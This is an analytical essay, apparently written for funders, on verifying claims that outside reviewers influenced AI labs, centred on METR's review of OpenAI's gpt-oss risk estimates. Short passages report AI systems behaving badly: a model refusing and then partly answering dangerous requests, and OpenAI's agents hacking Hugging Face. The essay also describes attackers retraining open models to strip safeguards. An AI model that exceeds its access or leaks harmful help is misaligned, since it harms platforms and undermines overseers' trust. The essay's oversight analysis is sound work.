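The expected gain also depends on the length of the period. Over 60 months, the original probabilities give an expected gain of 26.4 months, because "never" then means 54 months without the practice. A funder comparing several grantees should use the same period for all of them. It should also check whether the lab kept the practice. If the lab drops it in month 18, the grantee added at most 12 months, and the expected gain falls to 9.6 months.

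The 20% already covers the possibility that the grantee made no difference, so multiplying the result by the funder's confidence in the influence claim would count that possibility twice. The result also measures months of a practice, not safety.

### Records to keep from the start

Much of this work would be easier if grantees kept records before they knew how a lab would respond. The simplest record is a log of each piece of advice, with the date, the recipient, the exact text and the lab's reply. The log should also include what the lab was already planning, since the best time to ask is before the advice has had any effect. It should include rejected advice too, because three adopted proposals are much less impressive if the grantee made 60 than if it made four.

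Keeping a log would take only about 17 hours a year, assuming 100 entries at ten minutes each. Confidentiality is a bigger problem, because the log may describe unannounced models or policies, and a court could order the grantee to hand it over. Labs might also share less with a grantee that writes everything down for its funder.

File hashes offer a partial solution. The grantee sends the funder a hash of each month's log and keeps the log itself. If the funder later needs to check a claim, and the lab agrees, the grantee shows the funder the relevant log, and the funder confirms that it matches the hash. This proves that the text existed when the grantee sent the hash, but not that the lab received the text or that the grantee recorded every conversation.

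Grantees can also record predictions with the funder before the lab decides. In the invented case, the grantee might have written in March that the lab had a 60% chance of adopting a two-week minimum by the end of June if it received the proposal, and a 25% chance otherwise. The second number is an estimate of the counterfactual made before anyone knew the outcome, so hindsight cannot distort it. But the grantee has a reason to make it too low, so the funder could ask an independent forecaster for the same estimate, after telling them about coming laws and competitors' policies.

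An accurate prediction does not by itself show influence, because a grantee with friends at a lab may know the lab's plans without having changed them. A grantee could also submit many predictions and mention only the ones that came true, so the funder should number them and review them all. Specific predictions are more useful than general ones. For example, SecureBio found that early versions of GPT-5.5 sometimes refused a dangerous request but then supplied part of the answer. An evaluator with a finding like that could predict whether the lab's next model would do this less often, then repeat the test on that model.

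For small suggestions, a grantee could run an experiment. A grantee with comments on 20 reporting criteria could send a lab ten of them, chosen at random, and hold back the rest until after the lab's next system card. If the lab improved on eight of the ten criteria it received comments on and two of the others, the comments probably made a difference. Holding back comments would be wrong for urgent safety problems, and the experiment works only if the grantee has not already published the whole list.

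Finally, the grantee can ask the lab at the start to let the funder contact a named employee later. If the lab refuses, the grantee can still do the work, but the funder will know in advance that it has to rely on documents. For a small grant, a log and two or three predictions are probably enough. A grantee that cites its influence on labs to ask for millions should also arrange the contact.

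## OpenAI's published answers to recommendations on gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a language model that anyone can download and modify. Before the release, it asked outside experts to review its method for estimating the worst an attacker could do with the model. OpenAI and METR, one of the reviewers, each later published an account of which advice OpenAI had followed. Funders checking a claim of influence seldom have accounts from both sides, and here they can also compare both accounts with a published paper.

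OpenAI cannot recall an open-weight model like gpt-oss, and an attacker can retrain it to remove its safeguards. OpenAI's researchers therefore trained versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might, and tested whether any of them reached the "High" level in OpenAI's safety framework. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the retrained models generally did worse than o3, an earlier OpenAI model that was itself below High.

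The reviewers were METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They reviewed the method instead of repeating the tests because few organizations outside the major labs have the infrastructure to run them, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). They read an early draft of the paper and non-public details of the training data, and could question the researchers in a one-hour session.

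METR says OpenAI would consider only recommendations that proposed additional tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous capabilities, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and were feasible within 14 business days using obtainable data. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. These limits make a high adoption rate less impressive, because they excluded the advice that would have been slowest and most expensive to follow.

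### Eight or nine of 17

METR made 17 recommendations and labelled six of them high-urgency. It reports that OpenAI's model card credits METR with nine of the 17, but METR's table adds up to eight: five of seven recommendations on drawing out capabilities, two of six on additional tests, and one of three requests for information. OpenAI did not implement the one safeguard METR suggested. By this count, OpenAI implemented five of the six high-urgency recommendations and three of the other 11.

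The gap most likely comes from the sixth high-urgency item, a request for clear criteria for the High level. METR classifies it as partially addressed and leaves it out of the eight, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists it as implemented. Counting it would bring METR's total to nine.

This is hard to confirm because neither the card nor the copy OpenAI posted on a preprint server gives a separate figure for METR. OpenAI says the three reviewers together made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had labelled high-urgency. METR may have received its own figure privately, or it may have mistaken the pooled nine for its own.

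The pooled figures also seem to contradict METR's. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and six of the 12 urgent ones, the other two reviewers made only five recommendations but six urgent ones, which is impossible. OpenAI probably merged overlapping advice, and the figures would be consistent if SecureBio or Kang gave high urgency to one item that METR had ranked lower. OpenAI would then have acted on nine of METR's 17 recommendations, including the one ranked differently, and on two of the other five. Only the reviewers' original lists could confirm this.

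The published lists are also incomplete. OpenAI says it acted on 11 recommendations, but its list has ten entries, so one entry may combine two recommendations. It turned down another 11 but gives reasons for only three, all of them high-urgency. METR says OpenAI gave it reasons for the rest, but METR's post describes only the six high-urgency recommendations in detail.

METR made six urgent recommendations and reports that OpenAI at least partially addressed all of them, so the three refusals OpenAI published probably concern advice from SecureBio or Kang. One reviewer wanted OpenAI to stop using ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, when it decides whether a model is High. OpenAI refused because it thought no other test gave the same safety signal. METR had asked for more checks on ProtocolQA and a justification for using it. OpenAI's published answers pool the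 advice, so readers can't tell which reviewer recommended what, even where the reviewers may have disagreed.

### Checking both accounts against the paper

A funder can compare what each side reports about METR's six urgent items with the paper that OpenAI published.

| METR's request | OpenAI's answer in the model card | METR's verdict | What the paper contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA gives reliable results | Added training data and a similar test with unpublished questions | Implemented, because OpenAI fixed a version that overestimated performance | The new test and its results |
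| Train the model on tasks more like ProtocolQA | Did so and reported the findings | Implemented | The new training data, with OpenAI's own reason for adding it |
| Show how extra computing affects results | Added graphs for biology and hacking | Implemented, citing a graph for one test | Graphs for both subjects |
| State what an attacker with few resources could do | Clarified its assumptions | Implemented | An expert attacker with a computing budget of at least $1 million |
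| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Reported them separately | Implemented | Results for a version trained not to refuse |
| Give clear criteria for High, and justify them | Clarified the criteria | Partially addressed | A general definition, but no rule for combining test results |

The paper supports most of the verdicts, but neither METR's account nor OpenAI's is fully reliable. METR gives OpenAI too little credit for the graphs. It may give too much for the fourth recommendation, since an attacker who can spend a million dollars on computing is not short of resources. METR and OpenAI also describe different work as the response to the first recommendation, so a funder who read only one account would miss part of what changed.

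### The dispute over "High"

ProtocolQA was important to METR because o3 was already close to the High level, and this was the only one of four biology tests where it had fallen short of the expert baseline. A model's ProtocolQA result could therefore decide whether OpenAI classified the model as High.

OpenAI writes in the model card that it "clarified the preparedness criteria" and kept ProtocolQA as a required part of the assessment. METR agrees that OpenAI explained what ProtocolQA adds, but says OpenAI has not published which expert baselines a model would have to exceed, or why. Wallace and colleagues call the final decision "a holistic process" that also takes account of threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again after seeing the published paper, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but didn't share them, the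 reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

METR's verdict is better supported, because readers of the card cannot tell how many test thresholds a model must pass or whether other evidence could override them. The card does give indicative thresholds for individual tests, such as 36.4% on one new test, which is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. METR acknowledges that fixed thresholds are awkward when a lab adds new tests. As a compromise, it suggests that the lab update them regularly and show them to the public or to outside reviewers before testing begins.

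The disagreement changes the count by only one, but that item may have mattered more than several of the others combined, because without clear criteria, outsiders cannot check whether the test results justify OpenAI's conclusion.

### What OpenAI kept out of METR's account

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says the approval process led to one material edit but did not change its conclusions. METR's discussion of the criteria for High originally mentioned differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the mention because OpenAI considers the content of unreleased drafts confidential.

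Funders would most want to see this comparison because it could show whether OpenAI explained its criteria only after receiving METR's advice. The draft might also have contained something clearer that OpenAI later deleted. METR disclosed that it had removed the comparison, so funders at least know to ask for it.

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. The agreements let an assessor use its work in non-commercial research and publications if OpenAI approves in writing beforehand and the assessor reveals no confidential information without written permission. Confidential information includes the assessor's own work product, the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement. Under terms like these, an assessor might need permission even to show its funder the recommendations it made.

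OpenAI argues that these agreements allow it to share sensitive information, and that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It cites several outside reports it approved, including METR's on GPT-5. It offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results.

These are good reasons to protect experimental details that could help an attacker. They are less convincing as reasons to keep the deleted comparison private, because a draft explanation of how OpenAI classifies models would probably be of little use to an attacker. But a rule that covers every draft is simple to apply, and researchers may show outsiders more unfinished work if they know it will stay private.

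### How far each link holds

METR's claim to have influenced OpenAI can be graded on the five links from receipt to safety effect.

OpenAI certainly received METR's recommendations, since it names METR as a reviewer and describes what METR sent. It is also well documented that OpenAI considered them. They went to OpenAI's researchers and to its Safety Advisory Group, which, under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, recommends safeguards for the company's leadership to approve or reject. OpenAI then told METR which recommendations it had adopted and why it had declined the others. Neither organization has published what the advisory group thought of the advice.

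The evidence that OpenAI adopted recommendations is strong because several of the changes are visible in the paper. The agreement between METR and OpenAI is weaker evidence, since both benefit from a high count. But METR counted one fewer recommendation than it believed OpenAI had credited to it, which makes its account more credible.

It is less certain whether OpenAI would have made the changes without METR. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that the reviewers' feedback "led to changes" in the final process. The timing fits, because the preliminary results that METR saw came from an older model, and OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments after receiving the advice. But researchers often add graphs and explain their assumptions when they finish a draft. Wallace and colleagues also attribute the new training data to their initial experiments, which had shown that finding errors in protocols was the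 skill furthest below expert level. They and METR may have noticed the same weakness independently, or another reviewer may have pointed it out. A hypothetical funder who thinks each of the eight changes had a 50% chance of happening without METR would credit METR with four.

Almost no evidence shows that the advice reduced risk. The changes improved OpenAI's measurements, but neither side reports any effect on the released model, its safeguards or the decision to release it. Even with the extra training data, the retrained model did not reach the expert baseline for finding errors, and extra computing changed the results little or not at all. The checks therefore supported the release. They were still worth doing because a different result might have stopped it, but a funder cannot tell how likely that was.

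Outside commentators disagreed about the remaining risk. One AI safety researcher welcomed the review and did not think OpenAI had picked sympathetic experts, but found it unclear what the experts thought of OpenAI's overall conclusion. The researcher guessed there was a 25% chance that the model would, in retrospect, count as High for biological and similar risks. Another commentator thought the model posed almost no risk because it was much less capable than its test scores suggested. A third, who had worked in a laboratory, objected that such tests miss many of the practical skills involved. If so, better tests could remove only part of the uncertainty.

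### Whether labs have published such lists since

OpenAI said in November 2025 that it hoped to use this kind of review elsewhere. A limited search found no later list of adopted and rejected advice from OpenAI or any other lab. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute listed strong external testing among OpenAI's highlights, but a lab can arrange many external tests without reporting what it did with the advice.

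The closest parallels are METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists 12 issues, down from 23 in an earlier version, although some of the 12 are new. METR also traced one recommendation into Anthropic's final report. It had asked Anthropic to summarize redacted information about the differences between its models, and the final report mentioned an estimate and other details that Anthropic had shared with METR.

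The next review disclosed more. METR sent Anthropic a draft on 25 February 2026, and Anthropic returned a revised risk report on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists the issues METR dropped after this revision: two significant, six minor and one already resolved in private correspondence. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions and recommended that readers use the review of the original. Funders can see how METR's criticisms changed between drafts. OpenAI had METR remove similar information in the gpt-oss case.

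This evidence is also limited because METR compiled the list, and an issue can disappear either because Anthropic improved its argument or because it deleted the sentence METR had criticized. The changes were to what Anthropic wrote and may not have affected what it did. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, a power METR wants to replace with a right only to redact.

Corrections of small errors may be the easiest changes to trace. In another pair of reviews, METR (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative response. If a revised report corrects the count soon afterwards, METR's review is a likely cause, though Anthropic's staff could have noticed the mistake themselves.

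OpenAI's later work with METR has been more open about redactions, but no more open about advice. In August 2026, after six days at OpenAI, two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which examines how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They state that the report notes every redaction important to their conclusions. Greenblatt (2026) notes in a summary that OpenAI chose the period they could investigate. One critic argued that nobody should call the work independent while OpenAI controlled the redactions and any future access.

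### What a funder could still ask

A funder could ask METR for its original 17 recommendations on gpt-oss, with their dates and urgency labels, and for the source of the figure of nine. The funder could also ask which changes OpenAI had already planned when METR proposed them. It should ask the people who did the review, because METR limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved. SecureBio and Kang could help show which advice came only from METR.

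OpenAI could answer more of the open questions about this case than METR can. The funder could ask OpenAI which reviewer made each of the 22 recommendations, why it refused the eight for which it has published no reason, and which changes it had already planned before the review. OpenAI could also let an outside expert check a dated copy of its thresholds for High to confirm that it set them before the tests. It would not have to reveal the thresholds publicly.

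It would be most useful for the funder to ask OpenAI for the deleted comparison, which OpenAI could let the funder or a trusted intermediary read in confidence. If OpenAI refuses, the funder can compare the August 2025 version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* with the one that later appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. But both versions came after METR's advice, so comparing them would not reveal what OpenAI had written before it.

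The funder may also only need to wait for METR's confidentiality duty to expire. In one of the contract excerpts OpenAI published, confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so METR's agreement may differ. If it contains the same clause and the draft holds no trade secrets, the duty could end by August 2027.
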